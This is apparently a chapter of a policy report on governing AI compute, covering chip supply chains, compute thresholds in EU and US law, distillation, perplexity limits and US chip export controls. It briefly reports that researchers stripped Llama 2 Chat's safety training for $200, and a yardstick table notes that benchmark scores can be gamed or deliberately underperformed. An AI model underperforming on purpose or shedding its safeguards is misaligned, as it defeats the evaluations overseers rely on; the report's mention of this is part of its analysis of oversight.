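A published forecast should specify the event it predicts, the base year for methods, and the range and source of every input. It should give the probability for each year, including the chance that compute is never enough, and show which inputs affect the date most. Cotra published her inputs separately, with reasons and a spreadsheet that others could change. This allowed Hadshar to substitute the superforecasters' answers and others to later trace much of the error to a single growth rate.

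## Choosing where in the supply chain to intervene

Governments can intervene at any stage of the compute supply chain, from building the machines that make chips to training models on those chips. At the early stages they would deal with very few firms, but their rules would affect everyone who uses advanced chips. At the later stages they could write more precise rules, but would have to track more firms and sites.

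### From the lithography machine to the developer

An AI chip starts as a design, usually from Nvidia or Google. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC prints it on silicon with EUV lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. TSMC then packages the chip with high-bandwidth memory, most of it from South Korean firms. A cloud company typically buys the finished chips, installs them in a data center and rents them to developers.

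| Stage | Leading firms | Share |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | Only maker |
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon (US); Huawei (China) | 66%, 22%, 5%, 5%; 3% (late 2025) |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan); Samsung (South Korea); SMIC (China) | 72.5%; 5.9%; 5.4% (spring 2026) |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix, Samsung (South Korea); Micron (US) | 50%, 33%; 18% (spring 2026) |
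| Packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | Main supplier |
| Cloud | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle (US); Alibaba (China) | 26%, 19%, 16%, 4%; 4% (summer 2026) |
| Model development | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, SpaceXAI (all US-owned) | 38–50% of running AI chips (end of 2025) |

These shares measure different things. For design, Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* counts the computing power that five large designers shipped. The fabrication shares, from Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) and Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026), include simple chips as well as advanced ones. TSMC's share of advanced chips is probably higher. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reports that in 2020 TSMC had about 90% of the market for chips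 made with processes of 10 nanometers or finer.

The memory shares come from EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) and may already be out of date. Bernstein estimates that Samsung overtook SK hynix in the third quarter, with revenue of $8.7 billion against $7.6 billion (Kwon, 2026, in iNews24). SK hynix has long-term agreements with 14 major customers (Hsiao, 2026, in Digitimes), so it too has few large buyers.

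The cloud figures from Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026) cover all cloud computing. Ownership of AI chips is more concentrated. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that the five American hyperscalers own over 70% of the world's AI compute and Chinese companies own just over 5%.

The stage with the fewest firms isn't always the best place to act. A government could limit sales of EUV machines with the cooperation of only one company. But AI accounts for a minority of EUV work, so most of the effect would fall on phones, laptops and other products, and chips already in use would keep running. A cloud company, by contrast, can cut off a single customer within minutes.

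### Why compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms

Sastry and colleagues argue that governments can govern compute because it is detectable, excludable (its owner can keep others from using it), quantifiable and made by few firms. They compare it with the other inputs to a model and with the trained model itself.

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
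| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Few suppliers | High | Low | Medium | High |

The ratings are the authors' judgments, and some hold up better than others.

The largest data centers are **easy to detect**. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and today's largest sites draw many times that. Copying a dataset or reading a paper on a new training method leaves no comparable trace. But Epoch AI's search for data centers has missed most of the world's chips, and a photograph of a site doesn't show what its chips are computing.

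Compute differs most from data and algorithms in its excludability. Two people can't use the same chip's full capacity at once, and its owner can disconnect either of them. Once data or an algorithm is public, anyone can copy it at almost no cost. The American government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed.

Trained models are also easy to copy. After Meta published the parameters of Llama 2 Chat, researchers removed the model's safety training with one chip and $200. Sastry and colleagues therefore argue that rules on how people use models can't prevent the worst harms without rules on development, which still requires thousands of chips.

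**Quantifiability** depends on access to developers' records. Meta's records were enough for a close estimate of Llama 3.1 405B's training compute, but estimates for secretive developers can be off by a factor of 10 or more. A regulator that can demand records is therefore much better placed to estimate compute than an outside analyst. Records would help less with data and algorithms, because a regulator could count tokens but not measure their usefulness, and estimates of how fast algorithms improve differ enormously.

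The chip supply chain has a **small number of suppliers**, even compared with nuclear technology, which governments have controlled for decades. Each type of dual-use equipment that the Nuclear Suppliers Group covers has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while EUV machines have one. But chips aren't radioactive, so border guards can't detect them as easily as uranium. And someone who steals a trained model no longer needs the compute that produced it, whereas someone who steals a bomb design still needs uranium.

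### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

Sastry and colleagues distinguish three ways to use compute to govern AI. They disagree among themselves about which measures would be desirable, and present most as ideas to investigate.

**Visibility** means knowing who is developing advanced AI and how. One way to gain it is to make companies report large clusters. An American executive order of October 2023 required them to report the location and total computing power of any cluster in a single data center that had fast enough connections between its machines and exceeded 10^20 operations a second, about the 16-bit speed of 100,000 H100s. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A cluster just under the limit would need about nine months to match GPT-6 Astra's training compute, so the rule would still cover most sites that matter for the largest runs. Cloud reporting could also show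 who uses the chips, and chip tracking could show where they go.

**Allocation** means influencing who gets compute and what they use it for. The most ambitious example is a compute reserve, which would work somewhat like a central bank. One or more governments would buy most new AI chips at market prices, then sell or lease them at a pace they considered safe. In one illustration, the reserve reviews the risks every six months. If progress looks too fast, it fills only half of each order and keeps the remaining chips for at least another six months, using them for less risky work.

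This would now be very expensive. Buyers are spending nearly $1 trillion a year on AI chips and data centers. If chips account for two-thirds of that, holding back half the chips ordered over six months would tie up about $170 billion. The chips would also lose value as better ones came out. Subsidizing computing time for chosen projects is a far cheaper way to allocate compute, but it can't slow anyone down.

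**Enforcement** means preventing or punishing violations. One proposal is to build chips that communicate at full speed only with a fixed group of other chips. This would slow training runs that span several groups, because the groups have to exchange updates for all of the model's parameters after each batch of tokens. For Llama 3.1 405B, one set of updates takes up 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. If a group's connection to the outside carried one gigabyte a second, each exchange would take over 13 minutes. The group could still run finished models or train small ones.

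As of 2024 nobody made such chips, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues. Developers could also get around the limit by learning to exchange updates less often, but so far they have made little progress. The largest successful training run spread over separate locations reached about 0.1% of frontier scale, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*.

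### What the trends mean for each kind of control

**Inspection** is easier because the sites are large. A gigawatt data center takes about two years to build, which gives inspectors time to find it and agree on access before anyone trains a model there. Matching GPT-6 Astra in 100 days takes about 275,000 H100e, which would draw roughly 210 megawatts using the chips that SpaceXAI installed at Colossus 2. Inspectors who visited every site above 100 megawatts would therefore see any such run carried out at a single site. If a developer learned to divide the run among ten sites, each would need only about 21 megawatts, below that threshold. Better training methods also gradually reduce the power a run needs. If they improve threefold a year, matching GPT-6 Astra's performance two years from now would take a ninth of the chips.

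**Cloud providers** are a natural point of control because OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their compute. But Google, Meta and SpaceXAI own most of the chips they train on, and at the end of 2025 their AI labs used about half of the compute of the five leading developers. A rule limited to rented chips would miss most of that half. Providers also earn money from the customers they would have to refuse, so Sastry and colleagues would have a regulator decide who gets access and providers carry out its decisions. Some AI developers are also becoming cloud providers themselves. According to Haranas, Anthropic and SpaceX have entered the top ten cloud companies, with 2% and 3% of the market.

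**Chip designers** are becoming a weaker point of control because of custom chips such as Google's TPUs. In 2024 Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of data center GPUs at over 90%. Nvidia had 66% of AI computing power in late 2025, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the second includes custom chips. Google now sells access to TPUs widely, and Meta entered talks in February about deploying them, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026). Meta and Microsoft also design their own AI chips, though Epoch AI finds that they produce far fewer than Google and Amazon.

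A rule written for Nvidia would not cover chips designed by AMD, Google or Amazon. But all four companies compete for the same advanced fabrication, memory and packaging, so new designers do little to weaken controls applied at TSMC or the memory makers.

**Falling costs** weaken every kind of control. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year and hardware performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold, a model that costs $100 million to train today will cost about $1 million in three years. Sastry and colleagues reply that the most capable models will still need enormous compute as long as scaling works, so governments can keep governing those models. That answer is good if the greatest danger comes from whichever model is most capable at the time. But controls on compute can only delay the spread of a fixed ability, such as designing a pathogen. Sastry and colleagues accept this,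 and suggest using the delay, and the most powerful chips, to build defenses.

### Objections and replies

Governing compute could concentrate power. An agency that decides who may use large amounts of compute could favor its friends or suppress its critics, and companies could try to shape its rules to keep out competitors. Heim and colleagues point out that several of the 2024 paper's authors worked at OpenAI, and say that suspicion of their motives is healthy. A switch for turning off chips remotely would also attract hackers.

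A few companies already have much of this power and answer to fewer people than a government does, but giving a government control over them could concentrate power further. It would be better to divide the authority, for example by building chips that start a very large run only when several parties have approved it. This would make abuse harder, though it would also let any one of those parties block a useful project.

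Any limit on chip production raises prices, which hurts universities and poorer countries most. A government worried about misuse will also prefer to keep chips in countries with strong regulators, which are mostly rich. Sastry and colleagues would exempt small users. They calculated in 2024 that a training run of 10^26 FLOP would cost at least $100 million, far more than any university could afford. They also suggest reserving some existing cloud capacity for poorer countries at subsidized prices, since building data centers there would take years.

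The exemption avoids most of the harm to research, as long as governments don't also try to control small specialized models. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than 10^23 FLOP to train. A limit low enough to stop a dangerous biological model of that size would also stop a lot of harmless science. The subsidies for poorer countries are a weaker remedy, because limiting chips doesn't oblige anyone to pay for them.

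**Rival supply chains.** Countries that can't buy chips have a stronger reason to make them, so a government that cuts off a rival may later lose its influence over that rival. According to Epoch AI, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the largest source of AI computing power in China, after official sales of Nvidia's chips there paused. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC's revenue grew 20% in one quarter of 2026.

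Defenders of export rules reply that China was already trying to become self-sufficient. Both claims can be true. The rival supply chain is still small, with Huawei shipping only 3% of the computing power in late 2025. The objection applies much less to registration and inspection, which don't deny anyone chips. It applies strongly to remote switches, since few governments would want to depend on chips that another country could turn off.

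### Does chip regulation require mass surveillance?

This became a public dispute in 2026, after the AI Futures Project published Plan A, a proposal for the United States and China to regulate AI together. Each country would know where all the AI chips were, so neither would have to trust the other. According to Astral Codex Ten, several critics called this an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon".

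Under Plan A, chip factories, their customers and data centers would have to register and accept inspections. Customers would need permission to resell chips. Companies that train models would publish basic information, such as the size of their runs, and prove that they were running the code they claimed. Eventually either government could halt the chips remotely.

Astral Codex Ten compares this with American rules for controlled medicines such as Xanax, which also require drug factories and pharmacies to register and submit to inspections. Most people hardly notice those rules. The essay's guess is that Plan A would raise chip prices by a few percent and make the chip industry one of the most heavily regulated in the country. Buying a laptop or phone would not require a license, because consumer devices don't contain chips like the H100, which costs about $40,000.

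The comparison works well for factories and the buildings that house chips, but less well for the computations the chips run, because a data center processes other people's private information and a drug factory doesn't. Sastry and colleagues warn that careless monitoring of these computations could be disastrous for privacy. They hope that cryptographic methods will let a developer prove that it followed the rules without revealing anything else, but these methods still need research.

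The critics' worry is also more plausible over the long run. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on consumer hardware would take 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers, which nobody could assemble secretly. If training methods kept getting three times as efficient each year, matching that model three years later would take only 0.2% to 0.4% of them. Linking so many devices would still be extremely difficult, but a government determined to prevent it would have to watch ever smaller computers. If production of consumer chips seems likely to double, Plan A proposes taxing them or redesigning them so that they can't train AI.

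Astral Codex Ten concedes that Plan A would have substantial costs to freedom. The plan would regulate the chip industry more strictly, possibly tax consumer hardware temporarily, and, after 2030, ban training new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Companies would instead have to publish their research so that others with enough compute could build comparable models. The essay admits that a less idealistic government could adopt the ban without requiring companies to publish. That seems a more serious danger than surveillance of individuals, which the plan doesn't call for.

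### Guardrails, and matching aims to stages

Sastry and colleagues propose five guardrails:

- Exclude small-scale computing and chips not meant for AI. In 2022, data center AI chips were less than 1% of advanced chips and only about one in 400,000 of all chips.
- Collect as little private information as possible, and protect it well.
- Restrict compute in advance only when the possible harm is too large for penalties or compensation afterward to be enough.
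- Review thresholds and lists of controlled chips at least once a year.
- Limit the regulator's powers by law, with public consultation, protection for whistleblowers and the right to challenge decisions in court.

The first guardrail will be the hardest to keep. As costs fall, the computers it exempts will be able to support more dangerous abilities, and governments will be under pressure to lower the limit. Keeping the limit where it is means accepting that some risks need other remedies, as in the last row of the table.

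| Policy aim | Where to intervene | Measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know who could train a frontier model | Data centers | Registration and inspection of large sites | Misses runs divided among small sites |
| Know what developers are training | Cloud providers and developers | Reports of large training runs | Creates a store of trade secrets for spies to target |
| Stop a particular run quickly | Cloud providers | Cutting off access | Doesn't reach developers with their own chips |
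| Keep chips from a rival country | Lithography, fabrication and chip sales | Export rules | Encourages smuggling and a rival supply chain |
| Slow AI progress overall | Fabrication, memory and packaging | Production limit or compute reserve | Raises prices for everyone |
| Limit the size of runs anywhere | Chip design | Limits on connections between chips | Needs new chips, and developers may find ways around them |
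| Help researchers and poorer countries | Cloud providers | Subsidized computing time | Needs lasting funding and skilled users |
| Prevent harm from small specialized models | Outside the chip supply chain | Rules on release and use, and better defenses | Hard to enforce once people have copies |

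## Setting a compute threshold in law

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law places extra duties on a model's developer. Regulators can't test every new model, so the threshold gives them an easy-to-apply first filter for deciding which ones need close attention. A developer can estimate training compute from its plans before training starts, and regulators can check the figure against the developer's records.

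*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues for using compute only to choose which models to examine, and for basing decisions about safeguards on tests of what those models can do.

### The European and American rules

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is among the most advanced and therefore poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm. Its developer has to evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a much lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, which helps decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. Developers of general-purpose models without systemic risk mainly have to provide documentation and have a copyright policy.

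The Commission can depart from the 10^25 threshold in both directions. A developer whose model is above it can argue that the model doesn't match the most advanced ones, but can't rely on safeguards to make that case. The developer's duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

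In the United States, the revoked executive order of October 2023 also required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Three states have since adopted the 10^26 line. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use almost identical definitions. Anyone who trains a model above the line is a frontier developer, and has to publish basic information about the model and report critical safety incidents. The main duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, which also have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The laws define these as risks of killing or seriously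 injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion of damage, in one incident.

| Rule | Threshold | Revenue test for the main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | None | In force; enforceable since August 2026 |
| US executive order | 10^26 (10^23 for biology) | None | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | $500 million | In force since January 2026 |
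| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | $500 million | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | $500 million | Takes effect on January 1, 2027; plans and audits from 2028 |

The EU's duties for AI developers began in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

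New York originally defined large developers as companies that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models, according to the legal news site JD Supra. An amendment replaced this test with California's revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. At the H100 rental price and utilization used earlier, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $170 million. A startup could pay for this with investors' money while earning almost nothing, and its low revenue would then exempt it from the main duties in all three states, however dangerous its model was.

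### What counts toward the total

The three state laws devote one sentence to counting compute. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes the developer makes. None of the three has a rule for synthetic data or for errors in the estimate.

The Commission's guidelines are much more detailed. Developers have to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions.

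| Count | Leave out |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Evaluations and safety tests |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples that the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly available |
| Training other models whose parameters go into the new one | Training a larger model from which the new one learns |
| | Training separate models that score attempts during reinforcement learning |
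| | Research that helps only by teaching the staff something |

Every operation counts the same whatever its precision, so switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic doesn't lower the total. Developers may use either the counting method or the hardware method, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. That margin matters near the threshold, since a model estimated at 8 × 10^24 FLOP could have taken as much as 1.04 × 10^25.

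Developers must estimate a model's training compute before pretraining starts. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, they must notify the Commission within two weeks. Otherwise, they must keep monitoring the total throughout the model's development. The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

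### A borderline model

A hypothetical developer pretrains a model with 200 billion active parameters on 50 trillion tokens. It then does a lot of reinforcement learning, generating four attempts at each task and training on one of them. The attempts it trains on contain 20 trillion tokens in total.

| Stage | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^13) | 6.0 × 10^25 |
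| Generating all the attempts | 2 × (2 × 10^11) × (8 × 10^13) | 3.2 × 10^25 |
| Training on a quarter of them | 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) | 2.4 × 10^25 |
| Total | | 1.16 × 10^26 |

Pretraining alone puts this model well above the EU's threshold, so the developer must notify the Commission before pretraining begins. Whether the American state laws cover the model depends on whether discarded attempts count, because the total exceeds 10^26 with them and is 9.2 × 10^25 without them. The laws include computing for reinforcement learning, and generating attempts is part of that, so on the most natural reading they cover the model. But they don't mention discarded attempts, and a developer this close to the threshold could argue that those attempts don't count. It could also generate two attempts per task instead of four, which would bring the total to exactly 10^26. The laws apply only above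 that number, so they would not cover the model.

Suppose that another company fine-tunes the model with 10^25 FLOP. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model takes on a developer's duties if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. The original training used 1.16 × 10^26 FLOP, a third of which is 3.9 × 10^25, so this company has no new duties. But if it doesn't know the original total and can't estimate it, the guidelines substitute a third of the legal threshold, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the company does take on those duties. Whether the same fine-tuning creates duties can therefore depend on how much the original developer disclosed.

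The California and New York laws would probably not cover the company, because they define a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the threshold. Illinois's definition is looser. A draft of the Illinois law dealt with modified models explicitly, but the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) proposed deleting the passage, and the final law doesn't contain it. A court may therefore have to decide whether the original developer's compute counts toward the modified model's total.

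The one-third rule makes sense for finding companies that have substantially rebuilt a model, but it is a poor test of whether a modified model is dangerous. Researchers removed the safety training from Llama 2 Chat for $200, using far too little compute to reach any of these thresholds.

### How many models will cross the line

A fixed threshold covers more models each year as developers buy more compute. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Kumar and Manning (2025) estimated how fast that number will grow. They projected the world's AI compute, assumed that 30% to 40% of it would go into training released models, and divided that share among large and small models in the same proportions as in 2017–2023.

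Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) started instead from the compute used in the largest training run. It assumed that this would grow 4.6-fold a year and annual releases of notable models by 18%.

| Forecast | Threshold | Date | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning | 10^25 | End of 2028 | 165 | 103–306 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10^26 | End of 2028 | 81 | 45–148 |
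| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2027 | About 30 | About 10–80 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | 2030 | 235 | 61–528 |

The forecasts are fairly consistent. If Epoch AI's median rises at a steady rate between its two dates, it reaches about 120 models at the end of 2028, which is within Kumar and Manning's range. But both forecasts may overestimate the number of models above the 10^26 threshold, because the largest training runs have grown more slowly since early 2025 than in the years before.

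The number of models a regulator has to supervise may also differ from these counts. Some of the models will be available only in China, for example. On the other hand, Epoch AI counts a model and all its post-trained versions as one, and a law might treat some of those versions separately. Even so, the EU will have to either raise its threshold or supervise many more models than the roughly 30 that had passed 10^25 by April 2025.

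Kumar and Manning also considered a relative threshold, which would cover any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. The number of new models above it stays nearly constant, at a median of 14 to 16 a year through 2028. With GPT-6 Astra as the largest run, the threshold would now be 9.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is almost the same as the American states' threshold and nearly ten times the EU's.

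A developer can't calculate a relative threshold alone, because its rivals rarely disclose their compute. A regulator could solve this by publishing a figure at the start of each year. But models would still drop below the threshold because somebody else had trained a larger one, even though they were no safer than before.

### Which way a threshold should move

Better training methods make a fixed threshold outdated even if nobody buys more chips. If the compute needed for a given performance falls threefold a year, it falls tenfold in about 2.1 years. Across the plausible range of twofold to tenfold a year, a tenfold fall takes between one and 3.3 years. The EU agreed on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in December 2023. At the threefold rate, a developer could now use only 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP to match a model that took 10^25 FLOP to train in 2023.

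Some people conclude from this that the threshold should rise, because a model trained with 10^25 FLOP is no longer near the frontier. France and Germany pressed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025), and experts including Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. Others conclude that the threshold should fall, because abilities that worried lawmakers in 2023 now take less compute.

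Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on the purpose of the law. The EU and California both target the most advanced models, which favors raising it. A law meant to stop a fixed capability from spreading would have to keep lowering it. That soon becomes unworkable because the law would cover too many models. By May 2025, Epoch AI had already found at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP.

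The Commission can change the EU's threshold without new legislation, and Article 51 of the Act requires it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art (ai-act-law.eu). A review was among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, however, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and governments had urged one and tens of models were about to cross the threshold.

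California's Department of Technology has to recommend any changes to the state's definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after. It must consider whether developers can tell before training whether the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can check it. These are good criteria, and compute does well on the first two. The Legislature would have to amend the law for any recommendation to take effect.

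### Distillation and inference

Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs, lets developers produce capable models while staying under a threshold. Suppose the imaginary model above writes 5 trillion tokens of training text for a smaller one that has 30 billion active parameters and trains on 20 trillion tokens in total. Training the smaller model takes 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP and writing the text takes 2 × 10^24. The total of 5.6 × 10^24 is below every threshold for advanced models because it excludes the compute used to train the larger model, which the Commission's guidelines leave out and the state laws don't mention.

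New York's original law covered a distilled model with abilities similar to the larger model's if the compute cost more than $5 million, according to JD Supra. The smaller model here would have cost about $9 million, so it would have met the cost test. The amended law has no such rule. The EU can still designate a distilled model as posing systemic risk, but only after someone notices how capable it is.

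If developers had to count the larger model's compute toward a distilled model's total, a tiny model that learned a single skill from GPT-6 Astra would qualify as a frontier model. New York's original rule avoided this by requiring the distilled model to have abilities similar to the larger one's, but a developer can't be sure of a model's abilities before training it. A reasonable compromise would be for developers to disclose which larger models they distilled from, and for regulators to test any distilled model above a modest compute threshold.

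A threshold on training compute also ignores compute used at inference. Reasoning techniques can cut the pretraining compute a model needs roughly tenfold, partly because the model works longer on each problem, so a model trained with 10^25 FLOP might do what once required 10^26. Users can also improve a model after its release by giving it more time or better tools.

The developer of a model above the training-compute threshold can test what it does when given as much time and as many tools as users could give it. The developer's duties under EU law also continue for as long as the model is in use. Neither helps with a model that never crosses the threshold. A threshold on training compute can't reveal that model's heaviest users, but reports from cloud providers could, because those users would still need large numbers of chips.

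### Does more compute mean more risk?

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed threshold to work. Hooker thinks the threshold should at least change over time and be combined with other measures of risk.

The evidence mostly supports this criticism. Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold difference in efficiency among major developers' models, so an efficient developer could use 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP to match a model that an inefficient one trained with 10^26. California's law also leaves out most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, because they took no more than 10^26 FLOP to train.

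Heim and Koessler accept that compute is an imperfect proxy, but they argue that it is the best measure available before training and that a first filter can tolerate errors if closer examination follows. This argument works well for harmless models above the threshold, because their developers just spend some time and money on testing, but less well for dangerous models below it, because nobody examines them.

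The EU's design handles the mismatch between compute and capability better than the American state laws do. Its lower threshold covers more models, and the Commission can add others by designation or remove those that don't belong. The state laws set a higher threshold and give regulators no power to add models. This keeps the burden on developers small, but a highly efficient developer can build a model as capable as any the law covers and still be exempt.

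### Other yardsticks

Lawmakers could use other measures instead of compute or alongside it.

| Yardstick | Known before training? | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed amount of training compute | Yes | Simple to calculate | Becomes outdated |
| Share of the largest run's compute | If a regulator publishes the figure | Covers a steady number of models | Covers a model only until rivals train larger ones |
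| Benchmark scores | Only as a forecast | Measure ability directly | Developers can train for the test or underperform on purpose |
| Developer's revenue | Yes | Spares small companies | Misses well-funded startups |
| Perplexity | Only as a forecast | Reflects better methods and data | Misses most gains from reinforcement learning |

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. It is calculated from the loss, the average prediction error that the Direct Approach also uses:

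perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 10 means the model's prediction of the next token is as uncertain as a random pick among ten equally likely tokens.

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them only after showing adequate safeguards. They suggested measuring this by perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). This use demands more of a measure than a legal filter does, because the result would determine when development has to stop.

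Unlike a limit on compute, a limit on perplexity wouldn't become outdated as methods improve, because a developer who finds better data or a better design gets a lower perplexity from the same number of operations.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), publishing the company's own perplexity figures and offering to collaborate. But he argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push developers toward more reinforcement learning.

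The scaling law behind the Direct Approach suggests that a legal threshold based on perplexity would also be very sensitive to small measurement errors. Llama 3.1 405B's excess loss of 0.12 puts its perplexity 13% above the lowest possible. A model that could write a whole scientific paper and pass as human would be about 2% above it, which is a perplexity only about 10% lower than Llama's. Developers would have to test their models on the same text and keep that text out of their training data.

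Kaplan's point about reinforcement learning is the most serious objection, because such training can make a model much more capable without improving its predictions of ordinary text. Under a limit on perplexity alone, a developer could stop improving pretraining and still make its models more powerful. The compute thresholds in force today at least count the operations spent on reinforcement learning.

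## Restricting the sale of chips

Since October 2022, companies have needed a license from the American government to sell the best AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the rules and reviews the applications. It argues that models trained on such chips could help China develop weapons and carry out cyberattacks. In November 2026 it extended the rules to chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, which may have been their largest source of compute.

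### How a control works

BIS rates a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), leaving out sparsity:

TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × bits per number

An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Multiplying 1,979 by 8 gives its total processing performance (TPP), about 15,800. Its 16-bit speed of 989 trillion gives the same result, so a designer can't lower the rating by quoting the speed in a different format. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a license for export to China. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more also needs one if it has enough performance per square millimeter of silicon, since buyers could otherwise get around the limit by combining small chips.

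BIS refuses nearly all applications under a presumption of denial, but an exporter that meets the conditions has a real chance under case-by-case review. The review policy varies by destination, and BIS sorts countries into groups for this purpose. China is in group D:5, which contains the more than 20 countries under an American arms embargo, and BIS treats Macau the same way.

Whether a sale needs a license depends on where the buyer is headquartered as well as where the chips are delivered. A company in Singapore needs a license if its ultimate parent is in China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) keeps a presumption of denial for such subsidiaries, even for chips that the parent could apply to import into China under case-by-case review. The rules also apply to chips made in Taiwan, because they cover goods that foreign factories produce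 with American technology.

Other controls cover what China would need to make such chips itself. American and allied rules keep extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines out of China, though Chinese factories have been able to buy some older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory.

### From the A100 to the H200

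The sales figures in this table are estimates from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in April 2026.

| Date | American decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | License for chips above limits on both arithmetic and connection speed | Nvidia slowed the connections and sold China about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s |
| October 2023 | Stricter limits on arithmetic, whatever the connection speed | Nvidia designed the H20 and sold China about 1.5 million |
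| January 2025 | Diffusion rule: licenses worldwide, with caps for most countries | BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule |
| April 2025 | License for the H20 | Washington lifted the restriction in July, and China then restricted imports |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 | Orders were still unconfirmed in April |

Nvidia designed chips that stayed under each BIS limit but performed well on whatever the limit didn't cover. The H800 had the H100's arithmetic speed. The H20 had about 15% of that speed but faster memory than the H100, which arguably made it better at running finished models. The 2026 rule limits both arithmetic speed and memory speed, requiring a TPP below 21,000 and memory slower than 6.5 terabytes a second. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 40,000, far above the limit.

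The diffusion rule would have restricted chip sales to much of the world. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) calculated that each country in the middle tier, which included Switzerland and Saudi Arabia, could have imported the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s between 2025 and 2027. That is less than a fifth of what a developer would need to match GPT-6 Astra's training in 100 days. Industry and allied governments protested, and the rule never took effect.

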